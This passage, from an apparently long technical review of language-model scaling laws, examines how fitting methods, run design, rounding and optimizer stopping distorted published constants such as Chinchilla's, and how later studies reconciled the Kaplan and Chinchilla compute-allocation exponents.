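For example, if the smallest run has a loss of 3.0, and a box has E between 1.9 and 2.0 and K between 1.4 and 1.5, the lowest prediction for that run is 1.9 + 1.4 = 3.3. Every set of constants in the box overshoots by at least 0.3, whatever its exponent, so one calculation can rule out all of them.

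A second search bounds the predictions. It starts with the box that allows the highest loss at the target scale, discards boxes that cannot contain a near-optimal fit, and splits the others. It ends when the box with the highest remaining prediction lies entirely within the near-optimal set, to within a small margin. The same search in the other direction gives the lowest prediction. The band between the two is certain to contain the prediction of every near-optimal fit within the ranges of constants searched.

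Each end of the band took less than a minute to compute for the three-constant law, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei could certify how good a five-constant fit was, but they did not have enough computing power to calculate tight prediction bands for it. The best method for measuring this ambiguity is therefore not yet practical for the five-constant equation that most people use.

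### What a prediction band leaves out

The width of a band over near-optimal fits depends on a tolerance that somebody has to choose, so the tolerance is an assumed constant and the band is not a confidence interval. A 1% tolerance will often give a band too narrow to reflect the noise in the runs. For comparison, in ordinary least squares with ten runs and three constants, the usual 95% interval for a single prediction includes fits whose squared error is up to about 80% above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei also note that each observed loss comes from one run with one random seed, and that other seeds could change both the best fit and the near-optimal set.

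Like any tolerance around a single fit, the band also leaves out the effect of choosing a different measure of fitting error. On the same 217 Chinchilla data points, Czech and colleagues obtained a floor of 1.905 and a data exponent of 0.459 with squared errors, but 1.827 and 0.408 with the Huber penalty.

The most important omission is the possibility that the equation has the wrong shape. The synthetic data of Mlodozeniec and Frei show the effect, although they built the example for another purpose. The losses came from a power law whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10^18 operations. The fitted equation can reproduce this flattening only by adding a floor, which the true curve does not have. At 3 × 10^23 operations, the certified band for all fits within 1% of the best fit extends from 0.120 to 0.239, but the formula that generated the data gives about 0.045. Every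 near-optimal fit is therefore too high, and even the lowest prediction is more than two and a half times the true value.

Something similar happens with real models. The standard equation adds separate terms for model size and data, which implies that the benefit of extra data does not depend on model size. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this and estimated that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. The standard equation fitted the middle of the paper's grid of runs well. In the corners, where a model had very little or very much data for its size, it was off by up to several percent, too high in some corners and too low in others.

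They then held out three runs of about 10^22 operations, roughly ten times the largest budget in their main grid. The standard equation's predictions of the losses were off by 5.17% on average, while those of a version that raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power were off by 0.70%. Across five refits to different subsets of the data, the standard equation's average error varied by only about 0.28 percentage points, so judging the forecast by its stability under refitting would have greatly overstated its accuracy. The fitted power helped much less on a second public collection of runs, where it reduced the error at the largest scales only from 2.46% to 2.31%.

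Videau and colleagues also report that, at the compute levels of frontier models, the optimal token-to-parameter ratios implied by the two equations differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Fitting parabolas to equal-compute runs

Many developers avoid fitting all five constants at once. For each of several compute budgets, they train models of different sizes, plot the loss against the logarithm of model size, and fit a parabola. They take the lowest point of each parabola as the best model size for that budget. They then fit a straight line to the best model size against compute budget on logarithmic axes. The line's slope gives the exponent of the allocation rule, and its intercept gives the starting level. Hoffmann and colleagues introduced the method as their "Approach 2", and Meta, DeepSeek and others have since used it.

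Czech and colleagues showed that the method gives a wrong intercept even with perfect data. The reason is the shape of the loss curve at a fixed budget. Let w be the logarithm of model size relative to the best size. The standard equation then becomes

L = E + P·e^(−αw) + Q·e^(βw), with αP = βQ.

If α = β, then P = Q and the curve is symmetric about its lowest point. A parabola is also symmetric, so its lowest point falls in the right place. If α is larger than β, the loss rises more steeply for models that are too small than for models that are too large. A parabola cannot match this asymmetry, so its lowest point shifts towards the gentler side, which means larger models and fewer tokens.

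The size of this error is easy to estimate. Suppose the model sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, from 1/m to m times the best size, and let W = ln m. Keeping only the first asymmetric term of the curve gives a shift in w of about

(α − β)·W²/10.

For the original Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 and a range of 1/16 to 16 times the best size, this comes to 0.046, or about 5%. Czech and colleagues found an error of 5.1% in the optimal number of tokens in their noise-free simulation. With a range of 1/2 to 2 times the best size, the error fell to 0.3%. For a much more lopsided curve, with exponents of 0.465 and 0.155, the error over the wide range was 23%.

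The shift is the same at every budget, so it changes the intercept of the final line but not the slope. A team could therefore recover the exponent exactly and still choose the wrong model size at every budget.

Equal exponents (α = β) remove the bias only if the tested model sizes are centred on the best one. Nobody knows the best size in advance, so real experiments are often off-centre. When Czech and colleagues centred every simulated budget on three times the optimal number of tokens, the intercept was wrong even with equal exponents. When the offset grew from nothing at the smallest budget to threefold at the largest, the exponent was wrong too. Narrowing the range of model sizes reduces the error from unequal exponents but increases the error from off-centre sizes, so no single width is safe against both.

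For ordinary text, poor centring is probably the larger concern. The 2024 Chinchilla exponents differ by only 0.018, so asymmetry would cause an error of less than 2% even with the widest range. The Llama 3 results also suggest this. Czech and colleagues read the individual runs off a chart published by Meta and extrapolated to the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used for the largest Llama 3 model. The parabola method gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the five constants. According to the direct fit, training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million). In a simulation with the same fitted exponents, a narrow range of sizes and a drifting centre, the waste was only 0.2%. Most of the difference between the two methods on the real data disappeared after Czech and colleagues removed off-centre runs and budgets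 at which the curve had no clear minimum.

The 6.5% is estimated from one fitted equation rather than measured, and it assumes that the direct fit is correct. Even a 60% error in the number of tokens wastes only a few percent of the compute, because the loss changes little near its minimum.

Fitting all five constants directly removes the bias but makes the best values harder to find. In a noise-free example, Czech and colleagues found that the fitting error rose about 3.5 × 10^11 times as sharply in the steepest direction away from the best values as in the flattest. The flattest directions changed almost only the coefficients A and B. An optimizer can therefore meet its stopping rule before it has found accurate values for A and B, and stopping too early affected the published Chinchilla work.

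Their solution, called variable projection, uses the fact that the equation is linear in E, A and B once α and β are fixed. For each pair of exponents, ordinary least squares gives the exact best values of the other three constants, so the optimizer searches only over α and β. The ratio of steepest to flattest falls to about 11. In 9,216 fits to noisy simulated data, the worst error in the allocation exponent a was 34% with this method, 44% with the Chinchilla version of the direct fit, and 716% with parabolas.

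Variable projection makes the best fit easier to find, but other sets of constants still fit the data almost as well. It also requires squared errors in the loss itself, so it does not work with the usual Huber penalty on logarithms.

### Runs at a single token-to-parameter ratio

The choice of training runs can leave constants undetermined, however well the optimizer fits the data. Many teams train every model in a series at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, often about 20. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* why such runs cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of data.

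Let k be the ratio, so that D = kN. If the two exponents are equal, the standard equation reduces to

L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α).

The runs determine only the sum in brackets, so a decrease in B can cancel any increase in A. The table gives three pairs of A and B that produce the same sum, for a floor of 1.69, both exponents at 0.31 and a model with a billion parameters.

| A | B | Loss at 20 tokens per parameter | Loss at 200 tokens per parameter | Optimal tokens per parameter |
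| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 911 | 2.60 | 2.30 | 133 |
| 280 | 709 | 2.60 | 2.37 | 20 |
| 360 | 506 | 2.60 | 2.43 | 3 |

For a model of any size trained at 20 tokens per parameter, all three pairs give the same loss. A and B are therefore strictly unidentifiable from such runs, however many there are. Yet the optimal ratios the pairs imply range from 3 to 133 tokens per parameter.

With slightly different exponents, the two terms no longer fall in exact proportion, so the runs contain some information about each, but very little. Kricheli and colleagues measure this with a condition number, which compares how firmly the data fix the best-determined combination of A and B with how firmly they fix the worst. With a single ratio, it grows as 1/(α − β)². The gap between the exponents was 0.06 in the original Chinchilla fit and is 0.018 in the 2024 re-estimate, which makes the condition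 number about eleven times larger.

The remedy is to train at two or more widely separated token-to-parameter ratios. In the example above, runs at 20 tokens per parameter determine A + 0.395B, and runs at 400 determine A + 0.156B. The difference is 0.239B. If the second ratio were 25 instead of 400, the difference would be only 0.026B, and the same error in the measured sums would make the error in B nine times as large.

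Kricheli and colleagues turn this into a procedure. A team picks a lower ratio of tokens to parameters, looks up how far above it the upper ratio must be, and splits its runs evenly between the two, using the same wide range of model sizes for both. Before training, it calculates the condition number of the planned runs from published exponents. Ten runs at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 400 meet the paper's target of 100. With ratios of 20 and 100, whether the plan meets the target depends on the assumed exponents, because the condition number is 55 if they are 0.41 and 0.35 but 203 if both are 0.35. The target is a convention, and the condition number changes with the units of A and B, so the test is better for comparing plans than for judging whether a single plan is sound.

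Kricheli and colleagues were able to apply a quicker version of the test to 24 published sets of runs, of which 11 passed and 13 failed. The Chinchilla runs passed easily because their ratios range from 0.04 to 341. Most of the failures missed the target by less than a factor of four, which the researchers interpret to mean that the split between size and data is weakly determined, not that the fit is unusable.

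Their own experiments support the recommendation, but less firmly than the headline result suggests. They trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, on five collections of text. One set of runs used twelve fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other combined ten model sizes with twelve amounts of data in a full grid. The fixed-ratio runs gave fits that matched their own training data better, but the grid had the lower error on held-out runs in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, with an average error of 0.156 against 0.237. But the comparisons reuse the same trained models with different random starts for the optimizer, so they are far from 1,500 independent tests.

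The advantage was also much less clear in other tests. In a preliminary experiment at 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, the grid won 19 of 30 comparisons, which is compatible with chance. On subsets of runs from ten public releases, many of them of larger models, the two kinds of design won equally often. The mathematics of the single-ratio case is secure, but it is still unclear how much a wider spread of ratios improves forecasts for large models.

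In one of their results, on Wikipedia text, the fixed-ratio runs implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, while the grid implied C^0.68. With ten times the compute, the best model would have 2.3 times the parameters under the first exponent and 4.8 times under the second. The grid's exponent isn't clearly correct, because its fitted floor was zero, the lowest value allowed.

A wide spread of ratios can also increase prediction error if the equation is wrong. Runs at very low or very high ratios lie in the corners where Videau and colleagues found the largest errors in the standard equation. When they fitted that equation only to the low-compute edges of their grid, its error on the largest held-out runs rose from 5.17% to 14.63%, while the error of the version with the extra power stayed at 1.15%. Two ratios are enough to estimate A and B if the standard equation is correct, but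 they provide little evidence of whether it is. Kricheli and colleagues recommend adding a third ratio between them for this check when the budget allows, even though it makes the coefficients slightly less certain for the same number of runs.

Whether this matters depends on how the constants will be used. A team that trains all its models at 20 tokens per parameter and wants to predict the next one's loss at the same ratio does not need separate values for A and B. It can fit the combined coefficient, one exponent and a floor, and should report those three numbers instead of five. It still faces the trade-off between floor and exponent in the opening example. A wider range of ratios does not remove that trade-off; only runs over a wider range of compute, or outside knowledge of the floor, would help.

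## Re-analysis of a published fit: the Chinchilla constants

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 for the standard equation did not minimize the error on their own data. Their optimizer had stopped too early, and rounding then made the published fit worse. Besiroglu and colleagues showed this in 2024 without access to the original data, by reading the training runs off a chart in the paper.

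### Three estimates that disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in three ways how the best model size grows with compute:

- **Training curves.** They trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters for four different lengths each, and found which model had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels.
- **Equal-compute runs.** They fitted parabolas to runs at nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations.
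- **Direct fit.** They fitted all five constants of the standard equation to the final losses of these runs and calculated the allocation exponent, a, from α and β.

The intervals in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the bootstrap estimates. The last column gives the best model size for Chinchilla's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations.

| Method | Exponent a | Interval | Best model size |
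| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 67 billion |
| Equal-compute runs | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 63 billion |
| Direct fit | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 40 billion |

The table shows signs of a problem with the direct fit. Its interval is 14 times narrower than the next narrowest, overlaps neither of the others, and excludes the fit's own estimate of 0.46. Rounding does not explain the last of these, because the unrounded exponents give 0.4565, which is also outside the interval.

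The direct fit favoured smaller models because the optimizer failed. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed the result but attributed it, plausibly, to the data. They reasoned that the Huber penalty gives less weight to low-compute runs that fit poorly, so the direct fit follows the high-compute end of the slightly curved trend. The failure had little effect on Chinchilla, because they chose 70 billion parameters, at the top of the range given by the three methods. At larger scales the methods diverged further. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the equal-compute method gave 292 trillion training tokens and the direct fit gave 1,426 trillion.

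### Recovering 240 runs from a chart

The paper contains a scatter plot with one point per training run. A point's position gives the model size and compute, and its colour gives the loss. The plot is a vector graphic, so the file stores each point's coordinates and colour as numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues extracted these numbers, used the axis labels to convert positions into model size and compute, and matched colours to the chart's colour scale to get the loss. The number of tokens follows from the compute and model size.

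The recovered values are slightly imprecise. The colour scale has only 256 steps, so each loss is accurate to about 0.01. The model-size axis has no tick marks, so Besiroglu and colleagues had to assume that each label was centred on its value. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and excluded five from the main fit. Those five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute.

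They then refitted the equation with the original penalty and the original grid of starting points. The table gives the results, with bootstrap standard errors in brackets.

| Constant | 2022 fit, as printed | 2022 fit, unrounded | 2024 fit, 240 runs | 2024 fit, all 245 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.044) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) | 463.3 (145.0) |
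| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) |

The floor and the data exponent each moved by about four standard errors. B grew fivefold, but its standard error is so large that the change is not statistically significant. A difference this large across all five constants together would have a probability below 10^-48 if the unrounded 2022 values were the true optimum and the 240 runs were a random subset of the originals.

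The two fits nevertheless make similar predictions inside the data. For a model with a billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, the unrounded 2022 constants predict a loss of 2.635 and the 2024 constants 2.633. With 100 billion tokens, the predictions are 2.355 and 2.372. At the size of Chinchilla, which is outside the data, they are 1.92 and 1.97. The 2024 fit's higher floor and larger data exponent offset each other within the data but not beyond it. The correction also lowered the estimated further reduction in loss from scaling beyond Chinchilla, from 0.23 nats to 0.16.

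### Rounding the data exponent

The unrounded 2022 values survived as comments in the paper's typesetting source, where Besiroglu and colleagues found them. The paper itself gives β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849. That is a change of less than 2%, but the exponent applies to a very large number. For a run with 100 billion tokens, it multiplies the data term by

(10^11)^0.0049 ≈ 1.13.

The predicted data term is therefore 13% too high, or about 0.04 nats. Rounding E and α lowers the predicted loss, but for a model with a billion parameters this cancels only about a quarter of the error.

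Besiroglu and colleagues compared the fits by log-likelihood, where higher is better. The printed constants scored 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the new fit 880. Rounding accounts for 87% of the gap between the printed constants and the new fit, and early stopping accounts for the rest.

The relative error in the data term is approximately the rounding error in β times the natural logarithm of D. To keep it below 1% at 100 billion tokens, β must be accurate to within 0.0004, which means printing four decimal places. Measuring D in billions of tokens also reduces the error. The 2022 value of B then becomes 1.12, and rounding β to 0.28 causes an error of only about 2% at 100 billion tokens.

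### Averaging instead of summing

The first version of the 2024 replication showed that the 2022 constants fitted poorly, but didn't explain why. In their revised version, Besiroglu and colleagues report that Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the 2022 paper, then publicly confirmed the cause. The formula in the 2022 paper sums the Huber penalties of all runs, but the code averaged them.

Dividing the total fitting loss by the number of runs leaves its minimum in the same place but makes its slopes hundreds of times smaller. The optimizer, L-BFGS, stops when the slopes or the improvement per step fall below a fixed tolerance, so the division can make it stop well before the minimum.

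The small Huber threshold makes this more likely. A run that misses by more than the threshold of 0.001 adds to a slope at most 0.001 times the share of the predicted loss that the constant controls. If the data term makes up a tenth of the loss, the averaged slope for log B can never exceed 0.0001. By default, the version of L-BFGS in SciPy, a widely used software library, stops once no slope exceeds 0.00001. The averaged slope for log B meets that rule even when 55% of the runs miss in one direction and 45% in the other. With 400 runs and a summed penalty, the same imbalance would give a slope 400 times the limit, and the search would continue.

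Czech and colleagues explained that early stopping mainly affects A and B. The 2022 values look consistent with this. They are nearly equal, at 406.4 and 410.7, and their logarithms are both about 6.0, not far from the starting value of 5 in the grid. This is only suggestive, since two coefficients can be similar by chance.

*Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) still averages the Huber penalty, with the same threshold of 0.001, though it notes that the Chinchilla constants are disputed. Averaging is harmless if the tolerance is small enough. Multiplying the whole penalty by 1,000 and running the fit again is an easy check, because a converged fit will not change.

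### An interval that needed 600,000 runs

The same fault produced the narrow interval. Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the equation to 100 random samples, each containing 80% of the data. The optimizer stopped early in every refit, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and the refits agreed closely with one another. The interval of 0.454 to 0.455 therefore reflects how little the optimizer moved, and is almost no guide to how well the data determine a.

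Besiroglu and colleagues ran their refits to convergence and got a standard error of 0.018 for a. The corresponding 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, or 50 times the published width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published width would take 50² = 2,500 times as many runs. The refits used 240 runs, so that comes to 600,000, or closer to 500,000 without rounding the width up to 0.05. The original study had between 400 and 500 runs.

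The sampling method could explain only a small part of the discrepancy. If each 80% sample were drawn without replacement, the refits would share so much data that the interval would be about half as wide as it should be.

### From 70 tokens per parameter to 20

According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the 2022 constants imply that the best model has about 70 training tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had 20, in line with the other two methods, and the 2024 constants also give about 20. The exact ratio depends on the budget and on the rounding. For Chinchilla's budget, the formula gives:

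| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| 2022, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| 2024, 240 runs | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Rounding caused most of the visible misfit, but early stopping distorted the allocation more. Early stopping roughly tripled the recommended ratio, and rounding raised it by a further 60%.

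The wasted compute is modest by comparison. If the 2024 constants are right, a developer at this budget would waste about 11% of the compute by following the unrounded 2022 constants and about 20% by following the printed ones. Even a ratio three times too high would therefore not have made a model look obviously wrong.

Other researchers had used the five constants for purposes that the 20-to-1 rule does not cover. Besiroglu and colleagues list work on the trade-off between training and running costs, an estimate of the carbon footprint of training, the design of a small open model, and a widely read blog post about running out of training data. Their own organisation, Epoch AI, had also used the constants, including in a forecast of the compute needed to automate research. The Chinchilla model performed well, so checking its performance would not have revealed the error to any of these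 users.

### A second extraction

One objection to the 2024 analysis was that reading losses from colours adds noise, which could widen the interval. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, avoided this problem by using another chart in the Chinchilla paper, which shows the loss as a position on an axis. Their software recovered 115 runs, typically accurate to three or four significant figures. The refitted equation gave a central estimate of about 0.50 for *a*, with an interval about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the published width.

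The wide interval therefore doesn't come from reading colours. The main finding of the 2022 paper, that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, also still holds. But the two extractions are not independent experiments, because both use runs from the same study.

Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the constants of the main fit. This differs from Borgeaud's explanation but is compatible with it. A refit that starts from those constants and stops early will stay close to them, whereas one that converges will normally reach the minimum for its resampled data. Barkeshli and colleagues start their bootstrap refits in the same way, which saves time and is harmless if each refit converges.

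### How firm are the corrected constants?

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the sizes listed in the original paper's appendix for all 50 models differ from those a standard formula gives for the listed layer dimensions. The differences average 7.4% and reach 15.2%. A formula with an extra block of parameters in each attention layer matches 44 of the 50 listed sizes, but the original paper does not say which count was used in the fit.

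Schaeffer and colleagues found no significant change in any constant whichever model sizes they used, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. When they distorted the sizes on purpose, the kind of error mattered more than its magnitude. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed A but left α almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters from every size, up to about 40 million, gave values from 0.20 to 0.48 for α and from 1.57 to 1.90 for the floor. This bends the curve because a fixed number of parameters is a much larger share of a small model than of a large one.

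The corrected constants depend more on which runs are included than on how parameters are counted. Including the five excluded runs raises β from 0.366 to 0.452. Besiroglu and colleagues say their conclusions still hold, and report a = 0.512 and a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter. However, the exponents they list for this fit imply a = 0.567, and the full set of constants implies about 6 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget. Czech and colleagues fitted the 217 recovered runs below 10^21 operations and got a between 0.557 and 0.567, depending on the penalty. Their constants imply 6 to 8 tokens per parameter.

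Excluding the five runs is reasonable, because nobody would choose to train a large model on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and the standard equation is known to fit badly at such low ratios. But the close agreement with the 20-to-1 rule depends partly on excluding them, and the standard error of 0.02 on β does not reflect that choice. For budgets of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit.

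Agreement with the other methods is also weaker support than it seems, because the equal-compute method is biased. Czech and colleagues fitted parabolas to the recovered runs and extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget. Judged by a direct fit, the resulting split would waste 37.9% of the compute. Removing off-centre runs and budgets without a clear minimum reduced the waste to 12.5%.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of language models fix both exponents at 1/3, and that the data and architecture mainly affect the coefficients. They left out runs with too little training, fitted the remaining recovered runs with both exponents set to 1/3, and found good agreement. They also cite as support that 0.28 and 0.37 are both close to 1/3. However, 0.28 is not evidence for the theory, because it comes from the optimizer that stopped early. The 2024 fit's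 value of 0.37 is 1.6 standard errors above 1/3, so that fit does not rule out the theory, but it is also consistent with other exponents.

### What the recovered data cannot settle

The recovered runs were enough to show that the published constants were not the best fit and that the interval was far too narrow. Both conclusions hold even if the standard equation is wrong, because they concern how well the original team carried out its own procedure.

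Other questions can be answered only with the original records. Sun and Xiao note that the individual runs behind the equal-compute chart were never released as a table. More than 150 of the runs are missing from the 2024 data set, and nobody outside the original team can check whether they differ systematically from the rest. The training logs might show why the five excluded runs had such high losses. A β of about 0.37 is the better estimate if those runs failed for technical reasons. If they were normal, the equation has the wrong form for models trained on very little data, which changing the constants can't fix.

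Even complete records could not show whether the constants hold for other data, other training settings or larger models. That takes new training runs.

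## Controlled training experiments: what changes a fitted exponent

The two most influential scaling studies disagree about how fast the best model size grows with compute (C). Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that it grows as C^0.73, so a developer with more compute should use most of it on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that it grows roughly as C^0.50, with training data growing at the same rate. Their lowest estimate, 0.46, came from the faulty fit that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected. Two teams have since trained new models to find the cause of the disagreement, and they traced most of it to how the 2020 study counted compute and set up its training runs.

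### How far the recommendations diverge

The table applies Kaplan and colleagues' fitted formula, 1.3 billion × (C / (8.64 × 10^19))^0.73 parameters, to three of the compute budgets for which Hoffmann and colleagues published projections. The comparison is approximate because the older formula leaves out some parameters and assumes an ideal batch size.

| Training compute (operations) | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
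| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.7 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens |
| 5.8 × 10^23 | 800 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 67 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 41 trillion parameters, 0.5 trillion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 21 trillion tokens |

The recommended model sizes differ by less than a factor of two at the smallest budget, by a factor of 12 at Chinchilla's budget (the middle row), and by a factor of about 40 at the largest. The largest budget, in the last row, exceeds the roughly 10^24 operations at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their trends to break down.

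Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually raise it from near zero over the first steps (warmup) and lower it again towards the end (decay). Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model. Partway through such a schedule, the loss is higher than it would be if the decay had been set to end at that point, so short training looks worse than it is.

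### Changing one factor at a time

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by reproducing the 2020 result, then correcting its set-up step by step. They analysed over 900 training runs, covering 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and compute budgets from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 operations. At each budget they interpolated between runs to find the best model size, then fitted a power law to those sizes.

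The experiments started with the settings of the 2020 study: about 524,000 tokens per training step, a learning-rate warmup of 3,000 steps and a decay over 131 billion tokens. The table gives the exponent after each change, with 95% intervals in brackets. RefinedWeb is a large collection of web pages, and OpenWebText2 is a smaller one drawn from Reddit links. The last column shows the RefinedWeb fit extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget.

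| Set-up | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 | Best model at Chinchilla's budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 settings | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) | 0.864 (0.82 to 0.90) | 3 trillion |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) | 0.699 (0.66 to 0.72) | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.603 (0.57 to 0.63) | 292 billion |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) | 0.574 (0.54 to 0.61) | 183 billion |
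| Optimizer tuned, no decay | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) | 0.518 (0.49 to 0.54) | 77 billion |

**Counting the last layer.** The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left its parameters and compute out of their counts, which underestimates compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Small models then seem much smaller and less compute-intensive than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute. Kaplan and colleagues excluded vocabulary-related parameters because this gave cleaner trends across models of different depth.

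**Warmup.** The 3,000 warmup steps used 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens in total, or 6% of the warmup. The smallest models therefore had to train far longer than would otherwise be best to finish the warmup. At low compute budgets, this made the best model size smaller, because a smaller model can train on more tokens with the same compute. At higher budgets the warmup mattered less, and the best size rose quickly toward what it would otherwise have been. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

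**Decay.** The 2020 schedule was so long that the learning rate barely decayed in these runs. Matching the schedule to each run's length roughly doubled the compute the experiment needed and lowered the exponent by 0.03, less than a tenth of the total change. The last experiment used no decay and still gave an exponent of about 0.5. Decay lowers the loss substantially but has little effect on the best split between model size and data.

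**Tuning.** With a batch size of 524,000 tokens per step, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues searched for better training-optimizer settings on models of up to 108 million parameters. They found that the best batch size grew roughly as N^(2/3), while the best learning rate fell as N^(−1/3).

The order of the corrections could affect how much each factor contributes, but it hardly mattered for tuning. Tuning alone, with the old count and warmup still in place, lowered the exponent from 0.835 to 0.717. With the count and warmup already corrected and no decay, tuning lowered it from 0.602 to 0.497. The value of 0.717 also explains why Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88 directly and got 0.73 only after a mathematical correction for batch size.

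The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. On RefinedWeb, the power law with the 2020 settings had an R² of 0.999, slightly better than the 0.997 of the fully tuned version. The two curves of loss against compute also nearly overlapped, because the extra loss from poor settings offset the uncounted compute. Yet the two versions implied model sizes that differed by a factor of about 40 at Chinchilla's compute budget.

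The tuned value also has weaknesses. Porian and colleagues tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, which could bias the result towards that ratio. They argue from their existing runs that the effect is small. Their budgets were also far below those of the 2022 study, and they knew the exponent they were trying to explain. The loss floor was much less certain than the exponent. A run at about three times their highest budget fell on the predicted trend, but adding two more measurements to the fit moved the floor from 2.01 to 1.68 nats.

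### An explanation from parameter counts

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, came close to the same conclusion without training any models. They asked what exponent the Chinchilla equation would produce with the 2020 counting method and models as small as those of 2020.

The difference lies in the embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows roughly with the cube of the width if depth increases at the same rate. From the Chinchilla model sizes, they estimated

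total parameters = N + 47,491·N^(1/3),

where N here leaves out the embedding. A model with N of 1 million has 5.7 million parameters in total, and one with N of 1 billion has 1.05 billion. Between the two, N grows 1,000-fold but the total only 182-fold.

The best N then no longer follows a power law in compute. With the 2024 Chinchilla constants, the formula gives a local exponent of about 0.96 when the best model has 1 million non-embedding parameters, 0.61 at 100 million and 0.54 at 1 billion. The exponent approaches 0.51 for very large models. A single power law fitted over the 2020 range, from about 800 to 1.6 billion parameters, has an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants.

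Pearce and Song then trained five models with between 0.8 and 4.6 million parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding. They reconciled the exponents for the loss in a similar way. In the Chinchilla equation, the best loss approaches its floor as C^(−0.178). If the embedding is left out and the curve is fitted to small models with no floor, the loss instead falls as C^(−0.069). Kaplan and colleagues had reported C^(−0.057).

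In both explanations, counting was the largest single factor. One corrects the count for the embedding and the other for the last layer, but the two layers have the same number of parameters, so the corrections are about the same size. Learning-rate decay explains little in either. In Pearce and Song's tiny models, the exponent was 0.49 both without decay and with several decay lengths per model. Using one learning rate for every size, instead of the best rate for each, raised it to 0.58.

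The two studies differ on how much of the gap counting explains. It accounts for 0.13 of the total change of 0.34 in Porian and colleagues' experiments, and for nearly all of the gap in Pearce and Song's analysis. One reason is that Pearce and Song set out to explain an exponent of 0.73, which was already free of the batch-size problem, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected exponent. Pearce and Song also didn't identify the warmup problem, and their models were so small that the embedding made up much of each one. Porian and colleagues' step-by-step experiments are the better guide to how much each cause contributes, because they used about a thousand times as much compute and gave similar results on two data sets.

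### Can very small models support a law?

All of the identified problems are worst in small models. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues tested whether small models are still useful for estimating scaling laws. They fitted the standard equation to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it at 67 and 134 million, and tested it at 268 million.

They tuned much more than most researchers do. For each model they drew the batch size, learning rate, warmup, weight decay and three other settings at random from wide ranges. They tried between 826 and 934 combinations at each of the four sizes used for fitting, and 64 to 128 at each larger size. They then repeated the fit with fewer combinations per size:

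- With 4 combinations, there was no visible scaling law.
- With 16, the trend was too noisy to estimate reliably.
- With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly.
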